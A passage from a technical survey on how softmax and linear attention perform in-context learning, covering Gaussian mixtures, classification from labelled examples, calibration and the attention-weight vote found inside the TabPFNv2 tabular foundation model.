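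$$T(z) = VGUz + V\sum_k \alpha_k(z)\,m_k, \qquad \alpha_k(z) = \frac{\pi_k\,e^{m_k^\top Uz}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{m_j^\top Uz}}.$$

The first term is linear in the query. The second is a *gate*, an average of the cluster centres with weights that depend on the query. If the clusters have different covariances, the common factor no longer cancels, and the gate also gives more weight to clusters that are more spread out along $Uz$.

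Linear attention weights each cluster $k$ by its proportion $\pi_k$, which is the same for every query. Its output is $\sum_k \pi_k V(G + m_k m_k^\top)Uz$.

Suppose three quarters of the examples have inputs around $2$ and labels around $5$, and the rest have inputs around $-2$ and labels around $1$. Within each cluster, the input and label are jointly Gaussian with a covariance of $0.1$. If the score is $x_i x_q$ and the value is the label, the softmax output is $0.1x_q + 5\alpha + (1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the gate's weight on the first cluster.

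| Query | Gate weight $\alpha$ | Softmax | Linear attention | First-order expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.001 | 0.80 | −14.2 | −2.2 |
| −1 | 0.052 | 1.11 | −7.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 4.00 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 5.08 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 5.20 | 14.2 | 10.2 |

The softmax head returns roughly the average label of the query's own cluster. In linear attention, the first cluster contributes $7.575x_q$ and the second $-0.475x_q$, so the first dominates even when the query is at the centre of the second. Rescaling the output would not help, because the predictions for $2$ and $-2$ are negatives of each other at any scale, while the labels there are 5 and 1. The first-order expansion includes the average label, 4, and is accurate near zero, but it does not level off on both sides as the softmax head's output does.

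### Classification, where the gate is redundant

Linear discriminant analysis is a standard method for two classes that are Gaussian with different means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and the same covariance $G$. The log-odds of the positive class are then an affine function of the input, with weight vector $G^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$. Gabet and colleagues show that a softmax head on joined tokens outputs

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b + r\,\sigma(s_0 + s^\top x),$$

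where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s_0$ is the log-ratio of the class sizes. The other quantities depend on the head's weights. The last term is the gate. The head can produce the exact log-odds by setting $r = 0$, which gives both class centres the same value, or $s = 0$, which stops the gate from responding to the query. Not every combination of means and class sizes allows both, but at least one is always available.

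Unless the class means are exact opposites, every point where the gradient of the training loss vanishes is either optimal or a saddle from which the loss can decrease. Training can still fail, because the weights can grow without bound as the loss approaches its minimum. For two equal classes with opposite means in 20 dimensions, training from fully random weights had difficulty reaching the optimum, but it converged quickly when most of the relevant weights started at zero.

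However, this result is not about in-context learning. The two classes are the same in every prompt, so the head can store the boundary in its weights instead of inferring it from the examples.

Their formula also covers the in-context case, where the classes change between prompts but the covariance doesn't. If keys use only inputs and values use only labels, the linear part disappears and

$$f(x) = 2\,\sigma\big(s_0 + (m_+ - m_-)^\top U x\big) - 1.$$

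With $U = G^{-1}$, and with means for which $m^\top G^{-1} m$ is equal, this is exactly the expected label at $x$. The output now depends on $x$ only through the gate. For classes of equal size, the head still chooses the same class as linear attention, so recording only the chosen class would show no difference between them. Their outputs grow differently with the log-odds, however. At log-odds of 2 and 4, linear attention outputs 1 and 2, while the softmax head outputs 0.76 and 0.96.

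### Denoising, where the gate is essential

Gabet and colleagues' other task is to recover a point $x$ from a noisy copy $z$. The clean points come from two clusters with variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction, and the noise has variance $\xi^2$. The centres are equally far from the origin. The best estimate is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\xi^2}\,z + \frac{\xi^2}{\gamma^2+\xi^2}\,\big(\beta_1(z)\,m_1 + \beta_2(z)\,m_2\big),$$

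where $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that the point came from cluster $k$. This is also a linear term plus a gate, and a softmax head that attends to noisy tokens from the same clusters gets the gate exactly right if $U$ is the identity divided by $\gamma^2+\xi^2$. The equal distances matter because the probabilities generally include a correction for $\|m_k\|^2$, which a dot-product score has no way to supply.

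One head still fails in general because its value matrix multiplies both terms, which need different factors. It is exact only if $\gamma^2 = \xi^2$. Two heads are always exact in dimension two or higher. For example, when the centres point in different directions, each head's value matrix can keep one centre and cancel the other.

Any network of linear attention layers outputs a linear function of $z$, so its error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, no matter how many heads or layers it has. The theorem does not specify this amount, which varies a good deal. Gabet and colleagues trained two softmax heads almost to the optimum with centres $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\xi = 2$. For clusters of equal size with these settings, the minimum squared error is 2.99 and the best linear estimate has error 4.63. Adding a constant to the linear estimate reduces its error to 3.12, 4%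 above the minimum. Most of the gap in this case therefore comes from the missing mean term rather than from selection.

Selection matters more when the clusters are tight and well separated. If they shrink to two opposite points, each two noise standard deviations from the midpoint, the error of the best linear estimate is 0.20 times the signal's variance, compared with 0.069 times for the softmax solution. Adding a constant to the linear estimate doesn't reduce its error, because the two points are symmetric.

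The two-head solution changes with the positions of the centres. To handle new centres in every prompt, Gabet and colleagues add a residual connection, which carries an unchanged copy of $z$ past the head. The gate takes the centres from the prompt, and the copy corrects the factor on the linear term. One set of weights is then optimal for all pairs of equally distant centres and all cluster proportions, provided the two variances stay the same.

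### When one token determines the answer

A prompt can also contain a single relevant token among many irrelevant ones. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) models this as *single-location regression*. Each prompt has $n$ Gaussian tokens, and the label is the projection of one of them onto a hidden direction $v^*$. In one version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection onto another hidden direction, $k^*$. Both directions stay the same across prompts, so a model can learn them during training, but the position of the relevant token changes.

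A softmax head can solve this task with no error if its scores are the projections onto $k^*$ times a very large number. The linear head weights each token by 1 plus a multiple of that projection. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the linear head's lowest error is $1 - (1+f(n)^2)/n$, where $f(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The researchers derive this minimum assuming that the head keeps the two directions separate, and their simulations support this assumption.

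| Tokens in the prompt | Error of the linear head | Error of softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0 |

With 1,000 tokens, the largest projection is only about 3.2, so the linear head can't give the relevant token enough weight to stand out from the other 999. Longer prompts therefore make linear attention worse on this task, although they improve it in regression.

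Softmax attention does not become linear here, even though the tokens are Gaussian and the prompts are long. The limit at the start of this section holds for fixed weights, but this task requires larger scores for longer prompts. If the scores stay fixed as the prompt grows, the softmax eventually spreads attention over so many tokens that even the relevant one receives very little.

In another version, any token can be the relevant one, and the relevant token is shifted by $\sqrt\nu$ along $k^*$. For a fixed prompt length, the error falls as $1/\nu$ with linear attention and exponentially with softmax. With 100 tokens and $\nu = 100$, linear attention still has an error of 0.50. By a rough calculation, softmax can find the token when $\nu$ exceeds about $2\ln n$, but linear attention needs $\nu$ to be much larger than $n$.

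Variable prompt length also hurts linear attention that does not divide by the number of tokens. If the tokens contain no clue to the relevant position, and prompts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, the lowest errors are 0.50 for linear attention and 0.39 for softmax. Duranthon and colleagues also tried a normalised similarity that grows more slowly than the exponential. It handled variable length but fell further behind softmax as prompts got longer, so both the normalisation and the exponential contribute to softmax's success.

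### Real support sets

A table of continuous measurements with a numerical target is the closest match to the Gaussian case, particularly if it has thousands of rows from one population. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the one-dimensional formula gives a typical error of 0.07 with 1,000 rows and 0.04 with 4,000. With a dozen examples, as in many language-model prompts, it gives about 0.7, nearly as large as the output. The formula is only rough for so few examples, but scores clearly need to be small for a softmax head to act linearly on a short prompt. Text also violates the assumption that tokens are independent.

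Classification always produces clusters in the joined-token format, because the labels take only a few values. If each class forms a single cluster and the clusters have similar shapes, as the cooking sentences and reviews in the opening example might, a linear score can be enough to pick out the right class, and the gate mainly affects confidence. The gate becomes important when a class contains separate groups. Suppose "foo" covered cooking and football while "bar" covered reviews and weather reports. The model might have to identify the query's topic before using the labels, depending on how its internal representation arranges the four topics.

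Single-location regression resembles a lookup-table prompt, such as a list of names with arbitrary codes, where only one entry is relevant to the query. Duranthon and colleagues relate it to tests in which a language model must find one fact in a long text. They cite a 2024 comparison by Shen and colleagues of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models that replaced softmax attention with alternatives that need less computation did about as well as softmax models on general language benchmarks but consistently worse on retrieval.

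## Small transformers trained to classify from labelled examples

Researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label, rather than with squared error. The first gradient step on this loss still has a linear interpretation, but later steps don't because they depend on probabilities that the model must recompute for every example.

### One gradient step under cross-entropy

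With $C$ classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class. Stack these vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, so that the label scores for an input $x$ are $W^\top x$. Write $y_i$ for the vector with a 1 in the position of example $i$'s class and zeros elsewhere. If the classifier currently gives example $i$ the probabilities $p_i$, the gradient of its cross-entropy is $x_i(p_i-y_i)^\top$. At $W=0$ every class has probability $1/C$, so after one step with learning rate $\eta$ the query's label scores are

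$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \Big(y_i-\frac1C\mathbf 1\Big)\,x_i^\top x_q.$$

The $1/C$ part adds the same number to every label score, so it cancels in the final normalisation. That leaves $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$, as Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh showed in *Softmax > Linear* (2025). With two classes, the margin is exactly the linear reading with $M=\frac{\eta}{n}I$. The linear head that von Oswald and colleagues built for regression computes this margin with only a longer label.

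The formula depends on the inputs only through their dot products, so replacing each $x$ with a feature vector $\varphi(x)$ gives a step of *kernel gradient descent*. The label scores are then $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i,x_q)$, where $k(x_i,x_q)=\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x_q)$.

Softmax attention comes close to this form when all inputs have length 1. In that case $\|x-x'\|^2 = 2-2x^\top x'$, so the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ equals $e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2}$ times a constant. A softmax head divides by the sum of these terms, and its label scores are

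$$c\,\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}.$$

Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a *context-adaptive* learning rate, proportional to $1/\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$. The rate is small when many examples are close to the query and large when few are. This is a loose use of the term "gradient step", which normally produces one classifier for all queries with a rate that does not depend on the query. The kernel reading describes the same computation more simply, since the formula is that reading multiplied by $c$.

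Dividing by the number of neighbours affects the classifier's confidence. Suppose one query has 40 examples nearby, 24 from one class and 16 from another, and a second query has only 4 nearby, all from one class. If nearby examples count equally and the rest count for nothing, a constant learning rate gives margins in the ratio 8 to 4, so the classifier is more confident about the first query, despite its mixed neighbourhood. After the division, the ratio is 0.2 to 1, so the classifier is more confident about the second.

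### Points on a sphere

To test these constructions, Dragutinović and colleagues drew five class vectors at random on a unit sphere for each prompt and labelled all other points by their nearest class vector. The support set excluded the class vectors and usually had 20 points from each class, so picking the most common label would not help. Each model was a single attention head, without an MLP, that took joined tokens as input.

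The trained linear heads closely matched one gradient descent step from zero with the best constant learning rate, in 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions. Compared prompt by prompt on 512 prompts, the two gave nearly the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class.

In five dimensions, softmax heads matched their construction about as closely, after a grid search for the best $c$ and $\sigma$. The weights also had the predicted form. A head trained in three dimensions had $c = 7.15$, and its attention scores were 11 times the dot product of the example and the query. The formula reproduced the head's predictions with these values, but clearly did not with $c = 5$ and a factor of 8.8.

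Scores between $-11$ and 11 are far too large for the first-order expansion. An example 20 degrees away from the query gets about half the weight of one at the query's position, and an example 60 degrees away gets 0.4%. In the linear form, these figures are 94% and 50%. Linear heads therefore did badly on classes confined to a small arc of a circle. Even if the query was in the support set, nearby examples with other labels could outweigh it.

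The match was looser in ten dimensions, where training had not converged. The best $c$ in the grid search was near 8,000, and the trained value was still growing. Some heads, mostly on tasks with few classes, also learned the opposite strategy of attending to the examples farthest from the query and subtracting their labels, much as negative heads do in regression.

#### Kernel width and step size

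Unlike a linear head, a softmax head has a kernel width that training can adjust and a step size that depends on the query. Dragutinović and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing four models in two dimensions. Besides the ordinary linear and softmax heads, they trained a softmax head with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 and ran a kernel gradient step with the best width and a constant learning rate.

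The head with the fixed width gained little from its adaptive step. Its scores lay between $-1$ and 1, where softmax attention is roughly linear. The kernel step with a constant rate was about as accurate as the full softmax head but had a higher loss. Kernel width therefore explains the gain in accuracy, and the adaptive step further improves the predicted probabilities.

Part of this result was mathematically guaranteed. The softmax divides all label scores by the same positive number, so for a given kernel width it cannot change which class has the highest score. The adaptive step could therefore only have affected the loss.

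A further experiment showed where the benefit came from. From 10,000 prompts, the researchers kept 3,996 in which the points were unevenly spread around the circle, and placed the query in either the densest or the sparsest region. The best learning rate differed between the two regions, so no constant rate was best for both. The softmax construction used a smaller step in dense regions, where several classes tend to meet.

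#### When the fit does not last

These models saw new class vectors in every prompt, so they could not memorise the answers. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added an MLP and reused a limited number of sets of class vectors. With 16 sets, the model first learned to classify from the prompt, and its attention weights then resembled the kernel construction. As training continued, its accuracy on new sets fell while its accuracy on the 16 familiar ones kept improving, and the weights stopped resembling the construction. A simple formula may therefore describe a model at one stage of training but not later. With 512 or more sets, in-context learning lasted much longer.

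### Tasks with a known likelihood ratio

On the sphere, the researchers compared trained models with formulas they had derived for the architecture. Another approach is to choose a task whose best possible score is known. If an input $x$ has probability density $p_1(x)$ in one class and $p_0(x)$ in the other, its *log-likelihood ratio* is

$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

When the classes are equally common, this is the true margin, and choosing the label by its sign gives the highest possible accuracy.

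Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs and four heads per layer on two tasks of this kind in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*. Each prompt had 32 examples in 16 dimensions. In the first task, the classes had equal variances and means $k+\mu$ and $k-\mu$, where $\mu$ had length 1 and each coordinate of $k$ had a standard deviation of 3. In the second task, both means were zero and the classes had different standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, drawn between 0.5 and 3. All these quantities changed from prompt to prompt. An *oracle* given their values computed the exact ratio.

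| | Shifted means | Unequal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | $2\mu^\top(x-k)$ | $\frac d2\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\|x\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac1{\sigma_0^2}-\frac1{\sigma_1^2}\Big)$ |
| Accuracy of the transformer | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Correlation of the transformer's score with the ratio | 0.86 | 0.60 |

On the second task, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the transformer ordered the queries almost perfectly. The ordinary correlation is low because the true log-likelihood ratio can be very large. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, it is about 250 for a typical input from the wider class. An output of 10 already means the model is practically certain, so raising the score further has no benefit.

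#### What unequal variances rule out

On the second task, the linear reading of the raw inputs is right only half the time, whatever the matrix $M$. Its score changes sign when $x_q$ is replaced by $-x_q$, but $x_q$ and $-x_q$ are equally likely within each class. Dot products with the class means cannot help either, since both true means are zero.

A single softmax head on the raw inputs fails too, at least for long prompts. If its scores are $x_i^\top B x_q$, a class with standard deviation $\sigma$ receives attention in proportion to $e^{\sigma^2\|Bx_q\|^2/2}$. The wider class gets more attention for every query, so the head always predicts that class.

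The transformer must therefore compute something like the squared length of each input, which an MLP can approximate. Its in-context learning could still be linear in that quantity. If an early layer stores $\|x_i\|^2$, a later head could multiply each centred label by this squared length and the query's, both measured from their average. The resulting score for long queries would be positive if the positive class is the wider one and negative if it is the narrower one. Chaudhry and Gadkari did not test this version.

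#### Is the gap to the oracle a failure?

Chaudhry and Gadkari take the gap of 6.3 percentage points on shifted means as a sign that the transformer only approximates the right computation. But the oracle is given $\mu$ and $k$, while the transformer has to estimate them from 32 noisy examples.

It is easy to calculate how much this estimation reduces performance. Suppose a classifier averages the 16 examples of each class and chooses the class with the nearer average. Errors in these averages add noise to the direction between the classes and to the midpoint. With the experiment's settings, this classifier is right about 79% of the time, and its score correlates at about 0.88 with the true ratio. The transformer does only slightly worse, at 78.3% and 0.86.

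The same reasoning explains why the gap is so small on the other task. Only two numbers are unknown, and each class supplies about 256 coordinates for estimating its standard deviation. The different gaps are therefore weak evidence about whether the transformer uses a better algorithm for one task than for the other.

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* supports this explanation with a lower bound for a simpler task, in which the class means are exact opposites at distance $R$ from the origin. When $R$ is of order 1 or larger, any learner that has only the prompt needs a number of examples proportional to $d/R^4$ to reach a small constant error. If the means of all tasks lie in a shared $k$-dimensional subspace, a linear-attention classifier trained on such tasks needs only about $k/R^4$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, because its matrix $M$ has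 learned which directions matter. Chaudhry and Gadkari's task had no such subspace, since $\mu$ could point in any direction.

Larger shifts give better evidence of an approximation. When the standard deviation of $k$ rose from 3 to 9 at test time, the correlation fell to 0.57 and accuracy to 64.7%. A nearest-average classifier would be unaffected, because moving every input by the same amount leaves all the distances unchanged. The transformer evidently learned a form of centring that works only for shifts of roughly the size seen in training.

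#### The evidence about the mechanism

Chaudhry and Gadkari also argue that the transformer does not average labels by similarity, because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.33 with those of a kernel vote. They used the kernel $e^{x_i^\top x_q}$ on raw inputs, without fitting its width or subtracting the shift. In the first task, a typical input has a length of about 13, so the exponents for different examples differ by about 13, and one example usually gets most of the weight. The test therefore rejects a rule close to copying a single example's label, but a kernel vote on centred inputs with a fitted width might match the transformer's scores much better.

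In their ablations, removing the position information left accuracy on shifted means at 78.2%, as expected if the order of the examples does not matter. Freezing the key and query matrices at their random starting values reduced accuracy to chance, so the model needs a learned similarity. Accuracy was also at chance when inputs and labels were separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues got a two-layer model to merge such pairs in regression, but only with much longer training.

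To find where the answer arises, the researchers applied the final readout to the residual stream after each layer. In the shifted-means task, the result correlated with the true ratio partway through the network, but in the unequal-variances task the correlation stayed near zero until the end. First-layer heads also wrote strongly in the direction of the final readout in the first task, but hardly at all in the second. The researchers suggest that heads contribute directly to the answer in the shifted-means task, which is linear, and compute squared lengths for a later layer to use in the unequal-variances task.

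This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. The readout detects only information stored in its own direction, so a first layer that had already computed the complete answer in another direction would look inactive. Removing individual heads and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

### Several layers

Repeating a gradient step is harder under cross-entropy than under squared error. In regression, an attention layer can compute each residual by subtraction, but in classification the residual is $y_i-p_i$, where $p_i$ is a softmax of the current label scores.

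In the worked example, the inputs are $\pm1$ and $\pm0.5$, each labelled by its sign. At the start, every label has probability 0.5. After one step with $\eta=1$, the right label has probability 0.68 for the outer inputs and 0.59 for the inner ones. The residuals shrink from 0.5 to 0.32 for the outer inputs and 0.41 for the inner ones, so the inner examples now count for more relative to their size. The second step needs these new residuals, which self-attention alone does not provide.

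*On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) solves this with an extra attention layer after each step. The layer's keys and values are the vectors that represent the classes, and its query is an example's current prediction. Its softmax attention produces exactly the average class vector under the current probabilities, and the next step subtracts this average. Ordinary decoder-only language models have no such layer, but an MLP could perhaps approximate it, since the calculation involves only one position at a time. In the paper's language experiments, though, a single step often did almost as well as several.

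#### Attention to badly fitted examples

With a different loss, an ordinary softmax head can perform every step exactly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use the exponential loss, $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}$, with labels of $\pm1$. *Normalised gradient descent* divides the gradient by the loss, which gives the update

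$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\sum_i a_i\,y_i x_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-y_j\theta^\top x_j}}.$$

The $a_i$ are attention weights, and they are larger for examples that the current classifier $\theta$ fits badly. They don't depend on the query, unlike in the kernel reading, where an example gets more attention if it resembles the query. In the worked example, the four weights start at 0.25 each. After one step with $\alpha=1$, they are 0.20 for the outer inputs and 0.30 for the inner ones.

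The first layer starts from $\theta=0$ and weights all examples equally, and its classifier gives the linear reading exactly. From the second layer on, each example's weight depends on all the others. With more layers, $\theta$ approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. After $L$ layers, the error in direction is at most proportional to $\log n/(\alpha L)$. Plain gradient descent converges much more slowly, at a rate of $\log\log L/\log L$.

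Zhang and Cao also trained a single layer to imitate one step of *plain* gradient descent, and found that it learned the normalised version. They suggest that transformers may learn algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate. A simpler explanation is that a softmax layer cannot express the plain step, because it always divides by a sum. On their Gaussian training data, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss at a random starting point of length 1 is nearly constant, at about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The layer can therefore compensate for the division by enlarging its step by the same factor, which gives the step size their theorem predicts.

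The resulting layer generalises well. When applied repeatedly to prompts of 500 examples from Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions, it closely followed normalised gradient descent and consistently outperformed plain gradient descent. Looped models trained from scratch, in which every layer has the same weights, developed the same structure. But the setting favours this solution, because the input already contains the products $y_ix_i$, one token has an empty slot for $\theta$, and the model must output a weight vector rather than a label.

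#### Examples that move

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) started instead from transformers trained to output labels, with one softmax head per layer, no MLPs and up to five layers. Each prompt had 64 Gaussian inputs in seven dimensions, and each input's label was whichever of three random directions had the largest dot product with it. The models were about as accurate as logistic regression, and adding layers improved accuracy.

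Their weights showed no obvious pattern. The researchers therefore trained new models, randomly shuffling the input coordinates and class labels inside every layer and undoing the shuffle afterwards. This prevented the models from relying on any particular coordinate system. The new models behaved much like the originals. After averaging over five training runs, the probabilities that the two kinds of model assigned to the right class agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.98. The new models' weights were far simpler, and four numbers per layer described them well.

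Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the current vectors and labels of the support set, and let $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ also include the query, whose label starts at zero. With labels centred so that their entries sum to zero, each layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha\tilde XX^\top+\gamma\tilde YY^\top\big),\qquad \tilde X\leftarrow\tilde X+\alpha' AX,\qquad \tilde Y\leftarrow\tilde Y+\gamma' AY.$$

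In the first layer the query has no label, so it attends by similarity alone and receives an ordinary kernel vote. A one-layer model of this form therefore fits the kernel reading. The examples attend to each other by both similarity and label. In one simulation $\gamma$ was 5, so an example gave 148 times as much weight to another with its own label as to an equally similar one with a different label. Each layer moves examples of the same class closer together, and the classes move apart. The query moves with the class it most resembles, and the votes in later layers become clearer.

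Lutz and colleagues consider gradient descent a misleading description of this process, because gradient descent adjusts a classifier while the inputs stay fixed. The contrast with regression is less sharp than this suggests, since von Oswald and colleagues' GD++ also transforms the inputs at every layer, though without using the labels.

To test the rule's prediction about unlabelled examples, the researchers gave each prompt eight labelled examples and between 0 and 120 unlabelled ones, with the classes moved slightly apart. Adding unlabelled examples raised the accuracy of a five-layer transformer from about 75% to over 80%. An unlabelled example, whose label is zero, contributes nothing in the linear reading and only enlarges the denominator in the kernel reading, so it cannot change the predicted class in either. The gain therefore rules out both readings as complete accounts of this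 model, and it fits a process in which the examples modify each other.

The extracted rule only approximates the original transformers. Its outputs agreed with theirs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and matching outputs do not prove that the original weights perform the same steps. Lutz and colleagues also proved that the rule amplifies differences between classes, but only for classes that start out well separated, and in their main task inputs could lie arbitrarily close to a boundary.

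### Confidence and calibration

A classifier can choose the right labels and still give the wrong probabilities. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the labels occur. For example, of the queries where it gives a label a probability of 0.8, 80% should have that label. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well calibrated a linear-attention classifier is.

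In their task, labels are random even when the rule is known. Each prompt has a hidden unit vector $w$, and a Gaussian input $x$ has the label 1 with log-odds $\beta w^\top x$ and the label 0 otherwise. The true log-odds of a query are thus $\beta G$, where $G$ is a standard normal variable. For large $d$, the trained model's score behaves like

$$a_1C_\beta\,G+g\,\sqrt{\frac{a_2}{2r}+(a_2-a_1^2)\,C_\beta^2}.$$

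Here $g$ is independent standard normal noise, $r$ is the number of test examples per input dimension, and $C_\beta$ is a constant, about 0.207 for $\beta=1$. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the learned matrix, where $a_1$ is its overall scale and $a_2-a_1^2$ is zero if it treats all directions equally. The score therefore contains a rescaled copy of the true log-odds, noise from the limited number of test examples, and noise from errors in the learned matrix. More test examples reduce only the first kind of noise, and more training prompts reduce the second.

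A shrunken score can be optimal. With four examples per dimension, $\beta=1$ and unlimited training data, only a quarter of the variance of the score comes from the true log-odds. The best model multiplies the true log-odds by about 0.22, because a larger factor would also amplify the noise. If the model gets unlimited examples at test time, the noise disappears but the factor of 0.22 stays, so a query whose true probability is 0.88 gets only 0.61. The model always chooses the more probable label but is badly underconfident. A fixed matrix $M$ has the same weakness in regression.

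The number of training prompts affects calibration less predictably. Rysmakhanov and colleagues found that more prompts make the matrix more even, but can move the model from overconfidence to underconfidence or the reverse. With too few prompts and no penalty on large weights, training has no finite solution, because some matrix classifies every training query correctly and scaling it up always lowers the loss. If the labels carried no signal, this would happen below about $2d^2$ prompts, and a stronger signal raises that threshold.

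Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations closely matched its predictions. Linear-attention models with separately trained key, query and value matrices also produced nearly the predicted distribution of scores, with small deviations in the tails.

When Rysmakhanov and colleagues trained a softmax attention block in 32 dimensions with $\beta=4$, its scores varied noticeably less than the linear theory predicts and less than the true log-odds. More examples per dimension widened the distribution of scores and brought it closer to that of the true log-odds, as with linear attention, but more training prompts narrowed it. With $5d^2$ training prompts, the softmax model's cross-entropy was lower than the theory predicts for linear attention, and with $20d^2$ it was higher.

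The label coding may account for some of the difference. With labels of 0 and 1, the linear sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ includes half the sum of all the inputs, which carries no information about $w$. Labels of $\pm1$ would remove this part and, in the case with four examples per dimension, raise the share of signal in the variance from 25% to 41%. A softmax head avoids this noise because it subtracts the average label, at least to first order. The training method may also matter, because the softmax model had a substantial penalty on large weights and stopped training early. Both tend to shrink scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the softmax.

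## Tabular foundation models: a weighted vote and a nearest class mean

The classifiers described so far were small, and researchers trained each one on a single kind of task. Tabular foundation models bring in-context learning to practical work. Their support set is a labelled table, such as patient records with known diagnoses, and the query is a new row. The best-known family, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian inference.

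*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) points out that a language model can memorise facts such as the link between Paris and France, whereas tabular models mostly train on synthetic tasks. Their information about a particular table therefore comes almost entirely from the support set, which makes them a cleaner test of the linear and kernel readings than language models.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) gives maximum table sizes of 1,000 rows for the first TabPFN, 10,000 for TabPFNv2 and 500,000 for a rival model, TabICL. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) already builds on TabPFN-3.5, but the most detailed evidence about how such models combine labels concerns somewhat older versions.

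Biloš and colleagues compared three tabular foundation models on 49 classification datasets, most with between 500 and 2,000 rows. TabPFNv2 has 7 million parameters and a separate token for every cell of the table. In each of its 12 layers, one attention step mixes the rows within each column and another mixes the columns within each row. TabICLv2, with 28 million parameters, first compresses each row into a single vector, then adds the labels and sends the row vectors through 12 more layers. Mitra, with 76 million parameters, also has a token for every cell but keeps the label in a separate slot. The three models have almost the same accuracy, at 0.854, 0.864 and 0.860 respectively.

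### Four criteria for a simple rule

For each model, the researchers looked for a simple rule that reproduces its predictions. They call a rule a *faithful surrogate* if it meets the standard from the first section: a correlation of 0.85, an accuracy gap of at most three points, agreement on the class, and a match that survives a causal intervention. Agreement on the class means a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They require it because two classifiers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The intervention guards against accepting a rule that matches the intact model only because other components produce the predictions.

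### TabPFNv2: a vote at layer 9

The rule for TabPFNv2 uses the attention weights between rows at layer 9, counting from zero. Write $a_i^{(h)}$ for the weight that the query gives to example $i$ in head $h$. The probability of class $c$ is the total weight on examples with that label, averaged over the six heads:

$$\hat p(c)=\frac16\sum_{h=1}^{6}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} a_i^{(h)}.$$

These probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. Layer 9 is also where the answer becomes easy to read from the model's internal vectors. Biloš and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each layer's vectors, and accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9.

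The rule has the form of the kernel reading, since the weights are positive and sum to one, but the similarity that determines them is learned. Distances between the raw inputs explained 22% of the variance in the layer-9 weights, while distances between the vectors at layer 8 explained 48%.

The attention is far too concentrated for the first-order expansion, which is accurate only when every example's share stays close to $1/n$. The largest attention weight averaged 0.925. If one row among 1,000 has this weight and the others share the rest equally, its attention score is 9.4 higher than theirs. With the same scores, the first-order expansion would give that row a weight of about 0.01 and the other 999 rows a combined weight of about 0.99.

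The figure of 0.925 probably describes the most focused heads or queries. In tables of this size, a largest weight of 0.925 allows an entropy of at most about 0.8, but the mean entropy of the weights was 1.76, which is the entropy of about six equally weighted rows. Even so, a row with a sixth of the attention in a table of 1,000 rows has 167 times the weight it would have if attention were spread equally.

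To test whether the model needs this attention, the researchers made the layer-9 attention weights equal. On a panel of ten datasets, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This is good evidence that the concentrated attention is necessary, but it does not show that the vote is sufficient. Testing that would require keeping only the components in the rule, which means flattening the attention in the *other* layers instead. Removing the MLP from any single layer reduced accuracy just as much, so the vote depends on much other computation.

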